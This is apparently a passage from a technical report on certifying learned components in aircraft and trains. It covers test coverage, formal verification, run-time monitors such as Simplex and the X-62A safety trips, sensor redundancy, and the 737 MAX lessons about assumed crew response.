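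Publication of ED-324 has slipped several times. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. At that point, the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave a later target, the third quarter of 2026. In October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, due on 31 December 2026.

The FAA's more basic concern, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, is that the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small input changes, then show that the deployed system meets them. Measuring the finished model has limits too, but the objection is reasonable because a careful process is weaker evidence for neural networks than for conventional software, which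 has a long service record.

### Measuring coverage of the design domain

EASA expects the test data to cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness, but does not specify how to measure that completeness. It commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) to find practical ways of meeting its learning-assurance objectives. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement of the final report, Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the two-year project. Among other questions, they studied how to quantify how well a model will perform on new data. MLEAP did not produce an accepted standard method for showing that an ODD is covered, and researchers were still looking for one in 2026.

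Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose dividing the ODD into small cells and counting how many contain at least one test. They tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental successor to TCAS. They divided the height difference into 100 ranges, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, which gives:

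100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells

They then removed cells they considered physically impossible or harmless. For example, an aircraft with a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute can climb or descend about 530 feet in 10 seconds. If it is 1,000 feet above or below another aircraft in level flight with 10 seconds left, the two cannot come within 100 feet of each other, the limit used for a near miss. They also removed cells in which the aircraft were already moving apart. This left 76,416 cells.

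The existing test data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these cells, or 2.6 per cent. Low coverage was expected because the data came from earlier projects that had not aimed for full coverage, but the result shows that a very large dataset can leave most of the ODD untested. The method also lists the empty cells, which engineers can turn into new tests.

The researchers say that the reduction from 192,000 cells keeps every safety-relevant combination, but that depends on their earlier assumptions. Using all the system's variables would have produced 55 million cells. The researchers reached 192,000 by assuming level flight for the other aircraft and ignoring the previous advisory, although the system uses it as an input. Excluding cases where the aircraft are moving apart is also questionable, because a wrong advisory could send them back towards each other.

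Full coverage would not prove that the system is safe either. As Stefani and colleagues acknowledge, a cell counts as covered after a single test, even if the system gave the wrong advisory. A camera-based system would also need many more cells. Ten conditions with ten ranges each give 10 billion combinations, without counting what can appear in an image.

Engineers also need to know where the ODD ends. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, calculate its boundary from recorded operating conditions instead of relying only on experts. Every recorded point gives nearby conditions a score between 0 and 1, which falls with distance. If two points give a new condition scores of 0.5 and 0.4, the combined score is:

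1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7

A condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches a set threshold. This method can capture relationships that experts would struggle to write down, such as how weather affects landing speed. But the score only shows where data exists, and the model may still perform poorly there. For example, the runway camera's night images would count as inside the ODD despite the larger errors.

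### How much testing can show

Suppose a component has run for n hours without a failure. If it fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of such a record is e^(−λn). The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of λ at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n

For a system whose failure could destroy an airliner, the usual target is no more than one such failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

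Butler and Finelli made this case in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if a failure-free test is the only evidence, the software has only about an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. Both papers concern conventional software, but the mathematics applies equally to a neural network.

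Learned components make the problem worse. Test hours count only if the conditions match those in service, and retraining the model may introduce new errors that the earlier tests could not have detected. The number of tests can also overstate the evidence. If the runway network had been accurate enough on all 26,396 test images, the formula would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 8,800 images. But the simulator took one image per second on the same runway, so many of the images are nearly identical and the evidence is much weaker.

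Testing is more useful for less critical functions. At DAL C, the highest level in the ED-324 draft, a typical target is one failure in 100,000 hours, which takes 300,000 failure-free hours to show. The same fleet would fly those hours in about five weeks. The component could run in the background during normal flights, without affecting the aircraft, while engineers check its outputs. They would still need a reliable way to tell whether each output was right.

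### What researchers proved about ACAS Xu

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including those that nobody tests. The best-known example, from 2017, concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its original logic was a table of about 2 gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks, totaling a few megabytes, to imitate it.

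Each network uses the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds to score five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

Each network has 300 neurons of a simple type, which either pass on their input or output zero. For any given combination of neurons passing on their input, the network reduces to a linear formula that a computer can check easily, but there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote a program called Reluplex that ruled out most of them without checking each one separately.

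Researchers checked ten properties on a set of 45 neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. One property was that a network should never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They proved this for 42 of the 45 networks, for distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, with the network's own aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more. For other properties, some checks ran out of time, and some found inputs for which a network broke the rule.

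The proof covers every combination of inputs in that range, which testing could not do. But at those speeds the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting, too late for a correct advisory to help much. The proof also assumes that the sensors report the right distance and speeds. It covers a single advisory and does not show that a series of advisories keeps the aircraft apart.

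Verification tools have improved since then. Some can now handle image networks with millions of parameters, but they usually check only small changes to a single image. For example, they might prove that the runway network's answer stays within a metre if every pixel becomes up to 1 per cent brighter or darker. They cannot prove that the network finds the centre line in every image of a runway, because nobody can mathematically define the set of all runway images.

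Developers may have to give up image detail to get a proof, as the runway network shows. Its developers wanted to check it with Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, so they reduced each image from 128 × 256 pixels to 8 × 16 by averaging the brightest pixels in each block. This preserves a bright centre line but would probably erase a dark obstacle on the runway.

### Combining the evidence into a safety case

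No single method is enough, so engineers have to combine several in a safety case. The German research project safe.trAIn did this for a system that detects obstacles ahead of driverless regional trains. *Safe.trAIn*, by project partner Fraunhofer IKS, describes a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim (such as that the train detects people early enough to stop) into smaller claims and links each to its evidence.

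The researchers started from known weaknesses of AI and chose or developed a measure for each. One method, PROWL, detects objects that fall outside the ODD without needing labelled examples. The project also produced a way of describing a railway ODD, now published as the German specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004. German inspection companies assessed the concept, but this was not an approval of a working train. Fraunhofer IKS's account gives no detection rates, so the project is better evidence of how to build a safety argument than of how safe the detector is.

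Paul and colleagues build their argument for the runway camera around three properties:

- Intent means that the requirements describe what the users need.
- Correctness means that the component meets those requirements under foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity means that anything else in the component does no unacceptable harm.

Innocuity is the hardest to show. Engineers can find and remove conventional code that isn't tied to a requirement, but they cannot identify such a part in a neural network. Paul and colleagues therefore list the ways the component could fail and require that it or another part of the system deal with each one. They acknowledge that nobody can prove such a list complete for a real-world system.

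For example, the flight management system must report a failure if the results from all three cameras disagree for ten cycles in a row. This rule would catch a network that produces erratic answers. But if two cameras give the same wrong position, the rule does not require a report. That could easily happen if all three use the same network and the lighting differs from its training data.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a broader FAA-sponsored report published in June, reviews methods for testing learned components and for limiting the harm they can do in operation. It concludes that safety-critical use still requires significant advances in assurance and certification, and recommends new standards specific to AI. The project ended in September 2024, so the report does not assess the latest methods, but the gaps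 in the 2026 studies suggest that its conclusion still largely holds.

### Reinforcement learning and language models

Most of these methods assume that developers train a model on labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a model instead learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, with rewards for good results. Developers have no set of correct answers to check the model against. The model's actions also affect which situations it encounters, so even a small change in its behaviour can lead to conditions that were rare in training.

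Formal verification can still help if the finished network is small. Cofer (2023) reports a check of a Boeing collision-avoidance network that appears to have been trained with reinforcement learning. The check showed that the aircraft always turned away from another one flying dangerously close in the same direction, but it also found a case in which the aircraft did not turn away from an approaching one at minimum distance. Developers can correct such an error, but the check does not identify other properties they should have tested. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis in June 2027 of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning.

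Producing this evidence is harder still for language models. A pilot can describe the same problem in countless ways, so engineers cannot divide the possible inputs into cells as they can with height and speed. Several answers may be acceptable, and a small difference in wording can make one of them dangerous. A company that buys a model may also be unable to inspect its training data. EASA includes large language models in its long-term AI plans, but its 2024 guidance does not cover them.

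Developers can simplify the problem by restricting what the model may do. If a virtual co-pilot like the one Fan Li and colleagues tested could only display procedures from the approved manual, it could not invent a new one. Engineers could then measure how often it chooses the wrong procedure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this happens less than once in 1,000 requests, they would need about 3,000 requests without an error. That is feasible, but the requests would have to resemble what pilots say in a real emergency, and there are few recordings to take them from.

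## Limiting the AI while it runs

A learned component may fail in service, however carefully engineers test it. They can limit the harm by adding a simpler system that overrules the component before it does something dangerous. The simpler system then needs the strongest proof of safety, but it is easier to verify than the learned component.

### A capable controller and a trusted one

Engineers call the basic design the Simplex architecture. A capable but unproven controller, such as a neural network, normally controls the vehicle. A simpler controller, which engineers have verified by conventional means, is ready to take over. A run-time monitor checks the vehicle's state and the AI's commands and, if needed, switches to the simpler controller while a safe outcome is still possible.

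The trusted controller can do far less than the AI, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. For a train, it may only need to brake.

The monitor must not wait until the vehicle breaks a limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore lets the AI's command through only if:

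x(t + Δ) ∈ S

Here x(t + Δ) is the vehicle's predicted state at the next check, Δ seconds from now, if it follows the AI's command. S is the set of states from which the trusted controller can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on. If the predicted state is outside S, the trusted controller takes over immediately.

Suppose an AI is driving a train at a steady 30 metres a second (108 km/h) towards a point it must not pass, and the monitor checks every half second. Braking to a stop at 0.7 m/s² takes 643 metres, and the train covers 15 metres between checks. The monitor must therefore apply the brakes once the point is less than 658 metres away. A real system would add a margin for the delay before the brakes take effect, for slopes and for wet rails.

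The monitor does not depend on how the AI works, so engineers can retrain the AI without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the AI itself. The proof assumes that the sensor readings are correct and that the vehicle responds as predicted.

Engineers normally have to prove the trusted controller safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The system always keeps a backup plan that it has already checked, and follows that plan if it cannot verify a new one. In simulations of groups of F-16s, this prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

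In aviation, the main standard for such designs is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It sets out an architecture for using functions not built to traditional aerospace standards, and offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving such a function safe during design.

### What automatic train protection can and cannot stop

Railways have used this principle for decades with conventional systems. Automatic train protection (ATP) is the trusted system, and it supervises either a driver or automatic train operation (ATO).

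ATP calculates a braking curve, which gives the highest speed at which the train can still stop in time. If d is the distance to the stopping point and a is the braking rate:

v_max = √(2 × a × d)

A train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² may travel at 160 km/h when it is 1,410 metres from the stopping point, 95 km/h at 500 metres and 43 km/h at 100 metres. The European Train Control System (ETCS), the standard ATP on European main lines, warns a driver who goes too fast, then brakes the train if it does not slow down enough. The same limits apply when ATO is driving, so a fault in ATO should not take the train past the end of its permitted track.

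ATP can only enforce the limits it has. On the Cambrian line in 2017, it lacked the temporary speed restrictions, so it did not slow the trains. It also has no information about people or fallen trees on the track, so if the signalling shows the line as clear, it allows the train to run into them at full speed.

Learned perception is meant to fill this gap. *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation*, by Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues, describes Europe's Rail's plan to test it in early 2026 on a Czech regional line about 20 km long, with several unprotected level crossings. The automatic driving module brakes if cameras, laser scanners or infrared sensors detect road vehicles, livestock or other obstacles. An additional software layer connects these functions to ETCS, so engineers do not have to change the ETCS core. The paper reports no results and does not specify which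 parts of the perception system are learned.

In this design, the driving module's commands always stay within the ETCS limits. ETCS would therefore stop the train from passing the end of its permitted track, but not from hitting a cow that the cameras missed. A monitor can catch an error only if it has information about the danger from a source other than the component it is checking.

### Detecting an unfamiliar input

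One kind of monitor checks whether an image resembles the data the network learned from. It often compares the activity the image produces inside the network with the activity the training images produced. A bigger difference gives the image a higher score. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the system slows the vehicle, alerts the crew or enters a fallback state.

Engineers can set the false-alarm rate fairly precisely with conformal prediction. Suppose they score 999 ordinary images that were not in the training data and put the threshold at the tenth-highest score. A new image from the same conditions then has a 1 per cent chance of scoring above it. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies the method to flight tests. Its monitor learns from earlier flights how risky a situation is, and warns the pilot early enough to abort a manoeuvre.

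A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is far too high for a camera that takes ten images a second, because it means a false alarm every 10 seconds on average. Engineers could reduce false alarms by requiring five high scores in a row, but by less than one might expect, because consecutive images are so similar that one odd shadow could trigger all five. This would also delay a genuine alarm by nearly half a second.

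The miss rate is much harder to determine, because nobody has a representative sample of unforeseen situations. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of snowy scenes may miss most scenes with smoke. Unfamiliar images are also an imperfect guide to the network's errors. The network may handle a strange scene well, or overlook a person in ordinary daylight, where the monitor would detect nothing unusual.

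### When two sensors disagree

A monitor can also compare sensors. Suppose a camera and a radar each measure the distance to a ship with a typical random error of 5 metres (one standard deviation). The difference between them then has a standard deviation of about 7 metres. If the monitor raises an alarm when they differ by more than 21 metres, about 1 comparison in 370 will cause a false alarm. If the camera develops a constant error of 21 metres, the monitor will miss it in half the comparisons, but it will catch an error of 35 metres about 97 per cent of the time. A lower threshold catches smaller errors but causes more false alarms.

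The choice is starker when only one of the two sensors detects an obstacle. A train that brakes when either sensor detects something will rarely miss an obstacle, but it will respond to the false alarms of both. Braking only when both detect something leads to far fewer false alarms, but a miss by either sensor is then enough to cause a collision.

Suppose each of two detectors misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, and the train brakes if either detects one. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in a million cases:

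0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the first detector's misses have a cause, such as fog, that also blinds the second. The joint miss rate becomes:

0.001 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000051

If 5 per cent of one detector's misses share a cause with the other's, both will miss the same obstacle about once in 20,000 cases, which is about 50 times as often as if their misses were independent.

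Making the second detector ten times better in clear weather would only reduce the joint rate from 51 to 50 in a million. Reducing the shared causes from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would cut it to 11 in a million. Choosing sensors that fail in different ways is therefore better. Radar works through fog that blinds a camera, and a sensor fixed at a level crossing has a different view from one on the train. Two neural networks trained on the same images are less independent than they seem, because both may fail on whatever was missing from those images.

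Adding a third sensor allows a majority vote, but the vote gives the wrong result if two sensors fail in the same way. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at almost the same angle after the aircraft left Bilbao. The flight control computers, which did not use AI, relied on the two that agreed and lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent.

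### Safety nets for neural networks

If engineers know the right answer for every possible input, they can find all of a network's errors in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tested this approach on two simplified aircraft collision-avoidance systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. Both start from a table that lists the correct advisory for each combination of inputs, such as distance and direction. The researchers built the system in three steps:

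1. They trained neural networks to reproduce the table.
2. They ran the networks on every entry in the table and stored each wrong answer's input with the correct advisory. This list is the safety net.
3. They added a check module that looks in the safety net first. If the current input is there, the module returns the stored advisory. Otherwise it uses the network's answer.

The combined system therefore gives the correct advisory for every entry in the table even if the network is poor, though a worse network needs a longer safety net. The table shows the results in MiB (about a million bytes each).

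| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks got right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

On a desktop computer, both systems answered in less than a tenth of a millisecond, while collision avoidance needs about one advisory a second.

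The saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals of about 5 and 223 MiB with the 4,096 MiB or more that a full collision-avoidance table needs, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. A plain table of the correct advisories, with one byte per entry, would give the same answers without a neural network and take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. The researchers estimate that more compact storage could shrink their VCAS system to about 20 MiB. The test shows that the method removes the network's errors, but not yet that it saves memory on a real system. They acknowledge that a production version would be considerably larger than theirs.

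The guarantee also applies only to the inputs in the table. Real distances and angles fall between its entries, so the system rounds them to the nearest one. HCAS has 41 angle values for a full circle, about one every 9 degrees, so rounding could change the advisory near the boundary between "turn left" and "turn right". Christensen and colleagues cite a 2021 study that proved agreement over continuous ranges of inputs, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one time to closest approach.

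The method needs a finite table of correct answers, so it does not work for camera images. It also cannot correct errors in the original table or the sensors.

### The X-62A

The best-known test of a learned controller that a separate system can overrule in flight took place on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. From December 2022, the school and the US defence research agency DARPA let AI agents fly it. In 2023 the agents fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within 2,000 feet of it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents had learned from billions of simulated fights. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, so the team added one before the live dogfights.

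The Air Current reports that a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the AI and stabilises the aircraft, so the safety pilot, unlike the crew of Air France 447, takes over a stable aircraft. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve.

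The safety pilots could also disconnect the AI themselves, but *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that they never had to during the dogfights. DARPA's programme manager said they never had to during the flights leading up to the dogfights either. Kohler reports 21 test flights in total, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 before the dogfights began.

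This record is encouraging but short. If the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without an intervention would show with 95 per cent confidence only that pilots have to step in on fewer than about one flight in seven, but the team changed more than 100,000 lines of it over the course of the flights. None of these accounts gives the number of automatic safety trips, each of which would also have ended with a human flying. The safety pilots were expert test pilots who expected trouble, so their performance does not show how well an ordinary crew would supervise an AI.

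The safety trips made rapid changes possible. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could update an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours. DARPA (2023) reported after the first tests that live flights differed from the simulations. In later tests, Lockheed Martin tried algorithms that measure how closely an agent's behaviour in the air matches its behaviour in simulation, according to The Aviationist (2026).

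In April 2026 an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to fly the X-62A towards another aircraft. It made 27 interceptions in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026), which does not mention whether the safety pilots intervened.

### Taking over gradually

Switching abruptly to a backup manoeuvre interrupts whatever the aircraft was doing. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler method, which they tested on the X-62A in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, continuously predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level turn back the way it came. It then takes a weighted average of the pilot's command and the command for that turn, in which the backup's share is:

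λ = e^(−βm)

Here m is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have during the turn, and β determines how early the system begins to intervene. If m is in feet and β is 0.01, the backup's share λ is less than 1 per cent at a margin of 500 feet, 37 per cent at 100 feet and 100 per cent at zero.

This share rises to 100 per cent at the limit, so the pilot's command cannot cancel the backup's there, whereas it could if the share were fixed.

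The researchers completed all 14 test points in five flights, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. When the pilot pulled hard against a limit of 4 g, the aircraft exceeded it by a fraction of a g because its controls took a moment to respond. A human flew all these tests, so they do not show how Guardrails would work with a learned controller. The mathematical guarantee also depends on a simplified model of the aircraft that ignores wind.

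### The cost of a cautious monitor

A monitor that intervenes early prevents more accidents but also interrupts more safe journeys. On a railway, a more cautious braking curve means fewer trains fit on the line, because they have to run further apart. If engineers assume a braking rate of 0.5 m/s² instead of 0.7 to allow for slippery rails, a train at 160 km/h must start braking 1,975 metres before the stopping point instead of 1,410.

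False alarms add to this. If an obstacle monitor stopped a train needlessly once every 1,000 km, a fleet of 100 trains that each run 500 km a day would make 50 such stops daily. Each stop from 160 km/h would delay the train by nearly two minutes, even if it could set off again immediately and accelerate at 0.3 m/s², and could also delay the trains behind. Hard braking can also injure standing passengers.

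A ship that turns for an obstacle that isn't there may confuse other crews or head towards a third vessel. In aircraft, Christensen and colleagues note that TCAS II already produces frequent false alerts, which add to the pilots' workload.

A monitor that responds by handing control back to the crew can make the vehicle less safe. Suppose that, over 10,000 hours, a more cautious setting prevents one accident but causes 100 extra takeovers. If more than 1 in 100 of those takeovers leads to an accident, the setting does more harm than good. Engineers cannot work out the accident rate for takeovers from the monitor's design, because it depends on how well the crew takes over.

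## Proving that the human can do the part assigned to them

If a monitor hands control back to the crew, or an AI co-pilot leaves the final check to an officer, the vehicle's safety depends on what that person does next. Engineers often take credit for human action in a safety assessment, meaning they rate a failure as less severe because they expect the operator to notice and correct it. On the Boeing 737 MAX this expectation was wrong, and 346 people died in two crashes.

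### Where the assumption enters the calculation

An aircraft manufacturer starts with a functional hazard assessment, which lists how each system could go wrong and rates how bad the result would be. The rating determines how often the failure is allowed to happen. The table shows typical limits for airliners.

| Rating | Typical result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Major | More work for the crew, or less control over the aircraft | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
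| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, possibly with serious injuries | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours, and never from a single fault |

Engineers rate a fault's severity by its outcome after the crew has responded. Suppose a fault pushes the nose down and would destroy the aircraft if nobody acted. If the engineers assume that the crew will always correct it in time, the only result is some extra work for the crew, and they can rate the fault as major. It is then allowed to happen 10,000 times as often as a fault rated catastrophic, and a single broken sensor is allowed to cause it.

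The same assumption can be written as a number. As with uncaught machine errors, the accident rate is the failure rate multiplied by the probability that the crew does not correct the failure. If the failure happens once in 100,000 hours, accidents stay within the limit for catastrophic failures only if crews fail to correct it no more than once in 10,000 times:

1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

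An assessment can depend on this figure even if nobody has written it down. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), written by human-factors specialists from aircraft and avionics manufacturers, notes that hazard assessments contain assumptions about the crew but that no guidance explained how to validate them.

### What Boeing assumed about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), conventional software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

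The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version of MCAS worked. It was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either one was enough to make MCAS push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high 5 seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

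Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as major, even if the system moved the stabiliser as far as it could. It assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, pull back on the control column and immediately trim away the extra force. If the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing made them for all its models.

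Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but they did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would have set off several other alarms at the same time. The pilots therefore had far fewer symptoms to interpret. A US House committee later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a 2012 simulation, and had judged the result catastrophic.

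### What the crews faced

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nose lifted. The left and right displays disagreed about speed and altitude, and the first officer asked the air traffic controller for both figures.

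Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about 5 seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The flaps then came out for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they went back in, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The crew countered it each time until the last few, which they corrected only partly, and all 189 people on board died.

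A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several activations, the captain switched off the electric trim. He switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the symptoms of a false sensor reading and told pilots to leave the electric trim off for the rest of the flight.

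Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, its left angle-of-attack sensor began to read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The stick shaker started, the speed and altitude displays disagreed, and a general caution alert came on. MCAS pushed the nose down for 9 seconds, and the captain corrected only part of the movement. He fully countered the second activation, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down from the first.

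The crew then discussed the switches that cut off the electric trim, and apparently used them. They still had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, they seem to have turned the electric trim back on, and made two brief nose-up inputs. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

Pilots could perform the action Boeing relied on. The earlier Lion Air crew did so, and the Ethiopian crew apparently did too, at least for a time. But they took longer than Boeing had assumed to find the right procedure amid several alarms. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement of the stabiliser, whereas MCAS moved it in bursts, which may have looked less like a runaway.

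If crews failed to correct this fault only once in 10,000 times, two crashes would imply about 20,000 false activations. The NTSB describes three flights with the fault, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed on any of them. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman as saying they had found "a gap" between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and what happened.

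### What changed afterwards

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- Require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure.
- Require the same of manufacturers for all other US-certified airliners.
- Notify foreign regulators of the problem.
- Develop methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
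- Write those methods into the rules and guidance.
- Develop design standards for tools that show a crew what to do first when several alarms occur together.
- Require such tools on airliners.

Before the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors and activates only once each time the angle gets too high. Safety now depends much less on the crew responding quickly.

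The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires an airliner's manufacturer to tell the FAA about any system that changes the flight path or speed without a command from the crew, and to submit the system's failure modes and safety assessment. The flight manual must describe the system and how the crew should respond if it fails. The wording does not depend on how the system works, so it would probably cover an AI co-pilot that acts on the controls.

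The Act also requires applicants for new airliner certificates to show that they have used realistic pilot response times, based on test data or other validation, according to the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*. But this duty begins only after the FAA issues certain regulations under the Act. A separate provision, which has applied since 27 December 2022, requires new airliner types to have an alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew prioritise their actions.

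Congress exempted aircraft whose manufacturers had applied before 27 December 2020. For the 737 MAX, it instead requires FAA-approved safety enhancements. New 737 MAX aircraft must have them from one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the longest version, and all those in operation must have them from three years after that certification.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since September 2024, tightens the treatment of hidden failures and makes the criteria more consistent between systems. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, but none of the seven from 2019. The closest of the four to those seven is a 2014 recommendation for guidance to ensure that manufacturers justify the assumptions in their assessments of new technology. US manufacturers now have to disclose more about automatic systems, but that requirement does not give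 engineers a way to find out what crews will really do.

### Estimating human error with HEART

Other industries have long used human reliability analysis to estimate the probability that a person will get a task wrong. One widely used method is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985.

An assessor first assigns the task to one of nine general types, each with a base probability of error. The assessor then picks the conditions that make an error more likely from a list of 38. Each condition has a multiplier, which is its maximum effect, and the assessor gives it a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly it applies. With two conditions, the formula is:

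P = base × [(m₁ − 1) × w₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1) × w₂ + 1]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers and w₁ and w₂ the weights.

Suppose a pilot has to follow a procedure to switch off a faulty function. The base error is 0.003. The situation is unfamiliar (×17, weight 0.4) and time is short (×11, weight 0.5):

0.003 × [(17 − 1) × 0.4 + 1] × [(11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1] = 0.003 × 7.4 × 6 ≈ 0.13

The pilot would fail about once in 8 attempts. A second assessor who considers both conditions half as important would get:

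0.003 × 4.2 × 3.5 ≈ 0.04

That is about once in 23. Nothing about the pilot or the aircraft has changed, only the assessor's judgement of two weights.

The choice of task type can matter even more. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, gives a base probability of 0.16 for a complex task that requires a high level of comprehension and skill. An assessor who thinks the hard part is diagnosing the fault, rather than following the procedure, might choose that type. With the original weights, the formula then gives 7.1, which the assessor would treat as certain failure because a probability can't exceed 1.

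These results are still useful when they are far from the required error rate. If a safety assessment requires the crew to fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts, both 0.13 and 0.04 are hundreds of times too high, and the engineers need a different design whichever assessor is right. HEART is better at comparing designs than at predicting an exact error rate. With the first assessor's figures, for instance, an earlier alert that removed the time shortage would cut the error probability from about 0.13 to about 0.02.

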